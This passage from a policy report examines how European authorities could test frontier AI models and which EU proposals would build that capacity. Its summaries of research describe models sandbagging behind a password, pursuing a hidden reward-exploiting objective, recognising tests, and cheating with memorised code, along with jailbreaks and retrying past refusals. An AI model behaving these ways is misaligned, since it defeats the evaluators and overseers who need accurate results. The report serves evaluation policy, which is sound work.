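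The law also makes it hard for the AI Office to offer much in return. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of non-EU countries if a suitable confidentiality arrangement is in place. UK AISI isn't a regulatory authority, and the British government often stresses this because it helps the institute win developers' trust. The Commission might therefore have to send the information to a British regulator instead, or get the developer's permission.

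Classification is a separate obstacle. The EU and Britain have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2021, so they can exchange it in principle. But a country normally needs another government's consent to pass on that government's secrets, so the United States can stop Britain from sharing a finding that draws on classified American work. Britain would have good reason to respect a refusal, since it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States and has just had to lobby to get its access back.

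The AI Office may have a better chance of getting British findings from the developers, through the Code of Practice or a request for information. A developer might respond that a British government report is confidential, and it is uncertain how far confidentiality would protect the report. If the Commission pushed too hard for these reports, developers might ask the institute to put less in writing or show it fewer models.

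The British institute's published findings carry less of this risk. The EU's Scientific Panel could cite the Zero Energy results in a qualified alert about GPT-6.2 Astra, and the AI Office could then ask OpenAI for access to investigate. OpenAI already knows these results are public, and the EU could use them without asking the institute to break a promise. But the alert would still depend on OpenAI having let the institute test the model.

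## How much can be learned about a model without the developer's help?

European testers who get no help from a developer can still buy access to the public version of its model, read what the developer publishes, and study open-weight models of similar ability. This can be enough to show that a model is dangerous or that its safeguards fail, but it is rarely enough to show that a model is safe, because a model might fail a capability test for several reasons besides inability.

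### What an outsider can use

The public interface gives testers black-box access to the product that customers use, and lets them repeat questions easily. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. If Claude Fable 5.2 writes working attack code for a tester, other customers can presumably get it too.

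Developers also publish system cards, reports on how they tested a new model. These may include results for versions that outsiders can't buy, such as helpful-only models. But readers can't repeat those tests and rarely see full transcripts. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers sometimes report only results with the safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

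Testers don't need anyone's permission to get white-box access to an open-weight model. They can inspect it, retrain it and run it as often as their computers allow. Their findings apply directly only to that model.

| Source | Capability | Safeguards | Behaviour | Internal mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Shows a minimum; leaves the upper limit open | Shows whether known attacks work on the current product; leaves untried attacks open | Shows conduct in the situations tested; leaves open whether it would be the same outside a test | Almost nothing |
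| System card | Gives the developer's results, sometimes without safeguards; outsiders can't verify them | Describes the design and the developer's tests; omits details that would help attackers | Reports the incidents and tests the developer selected | Reports only what the developer chose to study |
| Open-weight model | Can be measured after retraining; the result for closed models is an inference | Shows how easily users can remove them; says nothing about a closed model's filters | Can be repeated under controlled conditions; another model may behave differently | Open to full inspection, though researchers understand only part of what they see |

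Researchers have occasionally learned something about a closed model's internals through its public interface. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover one layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They learned the width of the models' internal layers, but not what the models could do. OpenAI and Google have since made this attack harder.

### Refusals hide capability

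When a public model refuses a task, or a weaker model answers in its place, the result doesn't show what the public model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

Safeguards also stop legitimate work. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the guardrails on models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked its reverse engineering because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

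Testers can sometimes get past a model's refusals by repeating the request. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused the British institute's cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Closed products often have separate filters in addition to the model's own refusals, and the developer can see the repeated attempts.

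A tester who finds a jailbreak learns that the safeguards can fail, but may still underestimate the model's abilities. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training models to refuse harmless mathematics questions, whose answers are easy to check, and then using known jailbreaks to make the models answer. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92 percent compared with the original models. A jailbroken model's score on a dangerous task is therefore only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

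### Changing versions, closed accounts and late access

A public model can change while its name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 in March and June 2023 whether given numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent, partly because the later version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. Performance can also improve between versions, as in the AI Security Institute's two rounds of tests on Mythos Preview.

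Developers often let programmers choose a dated version of a model, which makes a test easier to repeat. But developers can retire that version, and the filters around the model may change even if the version doesn't. Outside testers should therefore report when they ran a test and which product they used.

Developers can also end a test by closing the account. Their terms of use generally restrict attempts to build weapons, write malware or get around safeguards, but a risk evaluator has to make such requests. CBS News reported that Anthropic had banned and reported accounts that misused Claude, after the company revealed use that could support the development of biological weapons. An undeclared evaluator could look much like those users to the developer. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers asked AI companies not to ban or sue people who tested their products in good faith.

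A public authority could register under its own name and ask for an exception, but the developer would then know which account was testing the model and could read the questions. The Commission has legal powers to deal with this, but universities and national institutes don't.

The public interface also gives access to a model only after the developer has decided to release it, and never to restricted models such as Mythos 5.2. Open weights, too, become available only after the developer has decided to release them.

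Finally, models can sometimes recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human judges. Current models may well do better. This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to Charnock and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived its testers, but Apollo Research warned that this might be partly because the model recognised the tests.

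### How many failed attempts are enough?

Limits on use create a statistical problem as well as a practical one. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack with probability *p* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest success rate still compatible with *n* failures at the usual 95 percent confidence level, set this probability to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

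*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that fails a task ten times in a row might still succeed about one time in four. A tester whose daily allowance covers only ten long attempts therefore can't say much about safety, however well they designed the test.

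Test results can depend heavily on luck. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the British institute's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If the model's true success rate is one in ten, a test of ten attempts will show no success 35 percent of the time, so UK AISI and CAISI could easily have reported that it had failed to complete the attack.

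An attacker can also make many attempts. After 100 failed attempts by testers, the upper bound on the success rate is 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who also tries 100 times has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers therefore need to make far more attempts than the attacker they have in mind. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 10 percent chance of success, they would need more than 2,800 consecutive failures.

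AISI puts the cost of a long run of its 32-step test at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 2,800 runs would cost about $240,000, so money alone doesn't rule them out. Getting a developer to allow that much use for simulated attacks, and keeping thousands of practice networks running, would be harder than paying for the runs.

The formula accounts only for failures due to chance. If the model refuses every time or deliberately underperforms, even a thousand failures don't put an upper limit on what it can do.

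Grey-box access can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a model would give a particular short answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text can calculate the answer's probability directly. This works less well for a long attack, because it can succeed in countless ways.

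### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) made the best-known case for deeper access. At the time, voluntary external audits of leading models had mainly looked at inputs and outputs. The paper argued that testers would learn much more if they could also retrain a model, examine its internals and see information about its development. Researchers have since compared the methods directly, usually by hiding something in a model and asking testers to find it.

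In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, which gave it a hidden objective, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only use the model through an interface, failed. One team is too few to show that such black-box testing can't work. The successful teams also benefited greatly from the training data, which testers don't automatically get when they have access to the weights.

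Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore their full performance without it. Better prompts were enough for multiple-choice questions. For programming tasks, only further training worked on the models whose abilities the researchers had hidden best. A black-box tester would have concluded that those models couldn't program well.

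Zora Che and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge against eleven attacks, some using only prompts and others changing the model's weights or activations. Further training undid even the best methods within just 16 steps. The success of attacks on the model's internals helped predict how well new prompt-based attacks would do, and usually gave a cautious estimate. Tests with access to a model's internals can therefore help estimate the risk from jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

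Deeper access doesn't always reveal whether a model is underperforming on purpose. In an exercise the British institute published in December 2025, one group took five models and trained some of them to underperform deliberately, and another group tried to identify which ones. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising but weren't reliable. Training on a single correct example consistently restored the underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

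Researchers planted the secrets in most of these experiments, and the models were far weaker than today's. The results are good evidence that black-box tests can miss things, but they don't show how often this happens with a current commercial model. How much access evaluators need also depends on the question. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests that in-depth evaluations and adversarial tests may require grey-box or white-box access, while less access is enough for simple benchmarks.

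### How the US government tests Chinese models

CAISI's work on Chinese models shows what a government can do with a foreign model when it can download the weights. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. It tested behaviour as well as capability, and found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

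A later CAISI test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed that the language of a question can change the result. The model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's positions about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Europeans can run this kind of test themselves in any language they need.

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of the company's published scores to rule out errors in its installation. It had also chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't leave out results it didn't like. The table shows some of the scores.

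| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Based on challenges from a university platform | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a sample |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |

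To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school testing. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>). If capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Converted to a more familiar scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

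CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested about two. The estimates could differ even if DeepSeek reported its scores accurately, because it could have chosen tests on which its model did well. Readers of any developer's system card have the same problem. The model may also have seen public test questions during training. But memorisation needn't explain the whole difference between the estimates, because leading models now score close to 100 percent on some public tests, which leaves little room for differences to show.

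CAISI has interests of its own. When it published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, according to NIST. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart of a widening gap between US and Chinese models in 2026 with an independent index in which the gap stayed roughly constant. European testers can check the results themselves by downloading the model and repeating the public tests.

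The Kimi K3 assessment was more limited because the two institutes published it on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests. In one, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never ran arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed, so other testers could examine the model on their own machines.

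The American models in this comparison had their safeguards disabled. A European institute could run the Chinese model, Kimi K3, and reproduce its results, but it would need American developers' help to reproduce the results for their models. If it tested the public versions of the American models instead, it might count refusals as failures and wrongly conclude that Kimi K3 was nearly as capable or more capable.

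Even testers who have a model's weights need to look beyond its scores. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, open-source programs with deliberately added flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code memorized from training contributed to the answer in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular forbade it. Counting only correct answers would have missed both findings. Governments can reduce the effect of memorization by using private test questions, Scale AI's Max Fenkell argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

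CAISI's future output is uncertain. Two former officials told Associated Press that staff at the centre, now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). The article, published in November, overstated the change when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing research. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3 in September and, later in November, asked for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

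### Do open-weight models give a preview of closed ones?

If the best open-weight models matched the best closed ones, European testers could learn most of what they need from models they can download. Several organisations have estimated how far the open-weight models are behind. Figures from Epoch AI, an American research organisation that tracks AI progress, appear twice in the table.

| Source | Published in 2026 | What it compared | Estimated lag |
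|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January, general capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | By November | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The British estimate is the most detailed for cybersecurity. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released seven months before it. The institute considers this second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

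The institute thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that the estimate doesn't cover other risks or predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag measured in months can be misleading when progress is uneven, because a model four months behind may be almost as good as the best models in a quiet period but much weaker just after a jump.

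On one test, an open-weight model roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview within about four months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Zhipu AI released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's own tests on the Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

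Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight competitors, and a single benchmark can't show that two models are equally capable overall. Epoch AI's longer estimate for GLM-5.3 uses a broader cyber index. Still, anyone with enough hardware can check Anthropic's results for the model.

Tests of one model are a poor guide to another model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Testers would therefore have learned nothing useful about Claude's safeguards from testing GLM-5.3. A model's tendency to deceive its users or break out of a test environment also depends heavily on how its developer trained it, so testers can't assume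 that two equally capable models will behave alike.

Testing an open-weight model gives a rough minimum for what the best closed models can do. AISI has always found the most capable cyber models to be closed, so if a downloaded model can take over a simulated company network, the best closed models very probably can too. A regulator could use such a result to justify examining the closed models more closely. The inference is safest for abilities where several tests show closed models ahead, because there are exceptions. Moonshot says the open-weight Kimi K3 beats two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software from scratch.

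The minimum also arrives late. GLM-5.3 came about four months after Mythos Preview. European testers could still have downloaded GLM-5.3 before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos, although criminals could have downloaded it then too.

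## What has been proposed to build European testing capacity?

Testing open-weight models gives Europeans only a late and partial picture of what frontier models can do, so the Commission and several governments want Europe to be able to test the leading closed models too. The Commission set out its plans in the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026, a week after the US government lifted its restriction on Anthropic's newest models. Ministers, members of the European Parliament and think tanks have proposed more far-reaching measures, which the EU has not adopted.

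### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

The European Commission intends to launch a dedicated call for an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models". It has not specified the capacity's legal form, but a call suggests that it will fund an outside organisation or consortium rather than build a new department. The capacity must cover cybersecurity, and the Commission also wants early warnings about risks in biotechnology and other areas. The capacity should start work in 2027, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

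It would mainly act as an external evaluator under the Code of Practice. If OpenAI needed outside testing for the successor to GPT-6.2 Astra, it could use the new European organisation instead of an American or British one. The testers would measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and OpenAI could fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI would then include the testers' report in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The office would then have European evidence about an unreleased model without using its formal powers.

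The Commission stresses that the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. In EU product law, such a body checks a product against the legal requirements, and manufacturers can't sell many medical devices without its certificate. Developers won't need a certificate from the evaluation capacity to release a model, and a favourable report won't protect them if the AI Office later finds an infringement. Developers may find this less threatening than certification, but one that dislikes the capacity's findings can choose another evaluator for its next model.

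The Commission also wants the capacity both to help developers comply and to support the AI Office's supervision of those developers. These roles could conflict. If the capacity were used to test a model for OpenAI in March, the Commission would have to weigh that contract before using the capacity in an enforcement case in September.

The Commission has also left open who will pay for each test. Charging developers would save public money but give the testers a reason to please them, a problem also seen at credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate. Public funding would avoid this, but free tests might drive away the private European evaluators that the Commission hopes to encourage.

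### Criteria for external evaluators

The Commission plans to propose criteria for who qualifies as an evaluator under the Code, and to bring evaluators and other experts together to improve their methods. Loose criteria would let a developer pick a weak evaluator, but very strict ones would leave so few qualified organisations that developers could more often use the Code's exemption for those that can't find a qualified evaluator.

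Developers want a say in such rules. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry practices that evolve quickly alongside government oversight. They have a point about speed, since the British institute needed a harder cyber test within months of the first model completing the institute's 32-step attack. The Commission could allow for this if its criteria set requirements for evaluators' independence and security but left the choice of tests open. It was still collecting views at the end of the year, ahead of its January workshop on embedded evaluation.

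### A blueprint for access

The Commission and ENISA are to write a "European Blueprint for structured access" by the end of 2026 for organisations that want to use restricted models for cyber defence. It will set out how developers can grant access to different kinds of users, such as national authorities, critical infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers, and what security each must have. Developers would tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations given access would share what they learned.

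The blueprint is guidance and will create no new obligations, so the headline of ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026) ("Brussels wants to force technology companies to follow its rules") is an overstatement. Developers still have a modest incentive to follow the blueprint, because the Code mentions staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer could therefore cite its use of the blueprint as part of its risk management.

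The Commission also promises contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws access. ABC Color reports that these should also prevent companies from retaining sensitive information, which could include the weaknesses a model has found in a bank's systems.

European guidance cannot restore access that Washington has forbidden, so the fallback would have to be another model. The Commission wants to open its AI Factories to organisations that test and run available models for cyber defence. These are EU-backed centres that give researchers and start-ups time on supercomputers. A hospital could use an open-weight model on such a machine to continue its routine search for security flaws, though that model would be somewhat weaker. An evaluator who needed to know what the withdrawn model could do would have to wait until access returned.

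### The ENISA and Joint Research Centre platform

The secure testing platform has the same deadline as the blueprint. ENISA will control access and combine the results, and the Joint Research Centre may upgrade a platform it already runs. A power company could use the secure platform to test whether a model can detect and repair flaws in a simulated copy of its network, without risking the real one. The Commission prefers to adapt existing simulations, known as cyber ranges, and hopes companies will contribute their own in exchange for aggregated findings.

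Participants must bring their own access keys, so they can use the platform to test only models they can already access. A developer can end a test by cancelling the key.

Risk evaluators also need realistic networks, although the platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act. Building such a network can take months, as the British institute found. The new evaluation capacity could avoid much of that work if it were allowed to reuse ENISA's ranges, but the Action Plan doesn't provide for this.

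### Money and deadlines

The Action Plan gives no budget for the evaluation capacity. It mentions €200 million for research and development until the current EU budget ends in 2027, but that money is for AI security tools and the security of AI itself. The nearest precedent for paid testing is the AI Office's 2025 tender, worth about €3 million a year. With the same income, the evaluation capacity could employ a small team but would be much smaller than the British institute.

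In early December 2026, the deadline for the blueprint and the platform had not yet passed. The evaluation capacity is due a year later, but that schedule is tight, because contracts under the 2025 tender took from nine to about 18 months to award. If the new call takes nine months, the Commission must publish it by the end of March 2027 to award contracts that year, and if it takes 18, the Commission would have had to publish it before the Action Plan. After the award, the winners would still have to hire people and build their tests.

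### European safety teams inside the companies

Hungary has made the most radical proposal, an informal paper published in October 2026 that calls for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said in Brussels on 1 December that the experts could join while a model was still in development, assess its risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* says that their presence in the laboratories would be mandatory. Hungary also wants the experts vetted in advance and given security clearance, and it wants national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model (caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*).

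Such a team would see a model long before its release, earlier than under any other proposal for Europe, and could watch how the developer handles incidents. A similar idea has come from within the industry. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for outside evaluators with permanent access to verify safety measures, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed his call to slow development. Amodei's evaluators would only check the company's work, whereas Hungary's could halt it. Tanács argues that voluntary promises are not enough and that governments must take over these initiatives.

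A mandatory team would require a new EU law, since the AI Act largely exempts testing and provides for no inspections of model developers. The EU can't order a company in California to stop training a model, but it could make inspection a condition of selling the model in Europe. European drug regulators already inspect factories abroad, and a manufacturer that refuses can lose the right to export to the EU.

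The host government is the harder problem, because another US order like that of June 2026 would also cut off a European evaluator in San Francisco, even one with a European security clearance.

Staffing would also be difficult. Placing five people at each of the roughly ten developers that received the Commission's safety questions would take about 50 people, more than the 40 or so in the AI Office's whole safety unit. The staff placed there would have to live near the companies, some of which could offer them much better jobs.

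Maria Federica Martino Lena agrees that access is necessary but doubts that it is enough. Developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions they have made. She proposes a public taxonomy, a common list on which every developer would show its choices while remaining free to make them as it sees fit. The AI Office could then compare, for instance, how OpenAI and Google treat refusals.

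This would cost little and would not require anyone to move to California, but it relies on honest answers. It would also make Hungary's plan more useful, because a team inside a company could check whether the declared choices matched what the engineers did.

### A European version of the British institute

Before EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November to discuss AI, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their safety and security risks, caleaeuropeana.ro reports. The Commission's evaluation capacity might meet that need. A more ambitious option would be a permanent EU institute modelled on UK AISI, with its own scientists, test networks and secure rooms, but no power to punish the companies it tests. UK AISI's budget of £66 million a year is a rough guide to the cost.

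The EU could fairly quickly copy the British institute's methods, since much of its software is public, and match its salaries. The institute's partnership with the US government would be harder to reproduce. CEPA traces it to Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence network, to which no EU country belongs. An EU institute would also have no intelligence service of its own, so it would have to ask member states for classified information about threats, which they guard closely.

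Even the UK's position proved fragile in September, when the White House asked companies not to share new models with the British institute. An EU institute could expect at least as much trouble. But much of its work wouldn't need early access. It could test released and open-weight models from the day it opened, and developers would be more likely to trust it with restricted models once it had shown it was competent.

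CEPA also notes that the British institute doesn't cover every risk, which is one reason specialised organisations such as METR and Apollo Research exist. The EU would probably need contractors even if it had its own institute.

### National institutes as the way in

Some proposals would build capacity in national governments first. Grimm recommends the British institute as a template and argues that pay, a clear mission and fast, flexible hiring matter most for attracting AI experts into government. The German industry association Bitkom wants Germany's new institute to follow the British approach "as closely as possible", with secure infrastructure and political support at the highest level, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

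A national institute can start work without an EU law and can use the country's own intelligence on threats. A developer may also find it easier to deal with one government than with a Commission that has to consider 27 member states. For Germany or France, which could afford €50 million to €100 million a year, this may well be the fastest way to build serious expertise.

Building separate national institutes would be an inefficient way for Europe as a whole to gain testing capacity. Five institutes the size of Britain's would need more than 750 people, many of them from the same small group of specialists, and each would have to negotiate separately with Anthropic and OpenAI. Smaller countries would depend on what the larger ones chose to share. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), but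 sharing confidential results would still require the developer's agreement.

Many governments are also behind on simpler tasks. In November 2026, more than a year after the deadline, sixteen member states had not properly named their national authorities for the AI Act, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). Ten had made only provisional decisions, and six, including Hungary, had chosen no authority.

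### A stronger AI Office

The EU could strengthen the AI Office instead of creating new bodies. Brando Benifei has demanded that the office get more testers and protection from political pressure. Calls for stronger enforcement also come from outside his centre-left group. Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of Ursula von der Leyen, has said that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk, and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-moving subject.

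Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, proposes that the AI Office move towards permanent posts for its technology specialists, whom it now employs on contracts renewed every year for at most six years. He also describes two administrative methods Britain uses to attract experts. It counts the cost of technical staff as research and development, which lets the institute pay them double the normal civil-service salary, and it approves whole classes of posts at once to speed up hiring. Farrell would also let the AI Office's experts report directly to the staff of Virkkunen and von der Leyen when a model suddenly becomes much more capable.

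Hiring more testers would cost little by EU standards. If each tester cost €200,000 a year including equipment and overheads, 100 more would cost €20 million a year. The Commission would find it harder to change the pay scales, because they apply to all EU staff and other departments would ask for exceptions too. Some new recruits might also end up doing other work, since Transformer reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities.

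Developers will be more guarded with the AI Office than with a separate institute. But the office depends less on their goodwill, because it can demand access to models on the European market. It doesn't have enough people who could use that access well. For released models, adding testers to the office would therefore achieve more per euro than creating an institute that first had to ask developers for access.

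### A European frontier developer

The most expensive proposal is for Europe to build its own frontier models. In 2025, von der Leyen compared the Commission's planned AI gigafactories to a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The Commission is also working with France and Germany on a European Frontier AI Initiative to pursue research bets, attract talent and help new companies. It has awarded the EUROPA consortium time on EU supercomputers to develop an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages.

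The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants to organise the initiative as a public-private non-profit, so that its researchers could pursue risky ideas without the commercial pressure to "release or perish". CFG cites an estimate by Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. Britain could run its testing institute for a decade for roughly the cost of one such training run.

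Computing power would come partly from the gigafactories and partly through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026. The act would prioritize frontier projects and give them EU computing resources in addition to those of the member states. Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve it.

The Commission plans seven gigafactories, with about €30 billion in investment, but they are already late. In October the body in charge postponed, for the second time, the deadline for consortia to express interest. mitk.am reports that governments needed longer to finish their budgets and commit money. Von der Leyen told leaders in Dublin that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty in general (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

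Europeans disagree about whether to pursue a competitive frontier laboratory. Max Junestrand, the head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, calls the idea wishful thinking and would concentrate on using the technology well. Mistral, which would be the obvious beneficiary of public support, replies that retreating would be a strategic mistake because much of the value stays with those who create the models. mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026) reports both views and says von der Leyen had moved towards Junestrand's by September. In July, Virkkunen had still argued that not building leading models would cost more than building them, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*.

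Even a very good European model would not let anyone inspect American models such as Claude or GPT. The Commission could read all of a Mistral model's training code without learning how Mythos 5.2 behaves.

Supporters can answer that people who have trained a frontier model make better evaluators, because they know how to get the best performance from a model and which internal records a developer should have. A European laboratory could also let public testers practise on helpful-only versions of its models and with full white-box access. Open-weight models already offer some of this practice, but nobody outside a developer sees a frontier model being trained.

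The second reply is that a good European substitute would strengthen Europe's bargaining power, even if it were not the best model in the world. It would make the Commission's threat to take an American model off the market more credible and a sudden American withdrawal less damaging. But Europe can get part of this advantage from Mistral's existing models or from open-weight Chinese ones, at a tiny fraction of the price.

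A publicly funded developer would also complicate enforcement. If the Commission restricted an American model while financing a European competitor, the American company would accuse it of protectionism, and the US government would probably agree.

An expert forum that the AI Office convened in April warned in its report against trying to replace every foreign technology with a European one, according to Agenda Digitale. The forum defined sovereignty as access to frontier models from any country, a choice of providers, independent audits of how the systems operate in Europe, and a share of the economic value. Under that definition, Europe could make progress on audits long before it had a competitive model.

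### Buying access together

In the Action Plan, the Commission says it will explore with member states whether to buy access to frontier models jointly. The access would be for general use, but a large contract could also help testers. The buyers could ask for advance notice of changes, dated versions that stay available, high usage limits and accounts that the developer won't close when a tester asks about malware. These are ordinary commercial terms, so a developer might accept them more readily than a regulator's demand.

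The EU's joint purchase of Covid-19 vaccines shows the strength and weakness of this approach. Member states got contracts that small countries could hardly have negotiated alone. But AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than planned in early 2021, and the Commission sued the company. A contract for AI access would offer even less protection against an American export order, because an American company couldn't lawfully honour the contract if doing so broke US law. Such an order would do more harm if European authorities had come to rely heavily on the model.

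### Alliances with other middle powers

Europe could also look for partners among countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have large economies but don't lead in AI. Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that twenty other countries have signed it and that the EU supports it. The Commission has a more modest plan, which is to make model evaluation a priority in its talks with partner countries and to work through the existing international network of institutes, which UK AISI coordinates.

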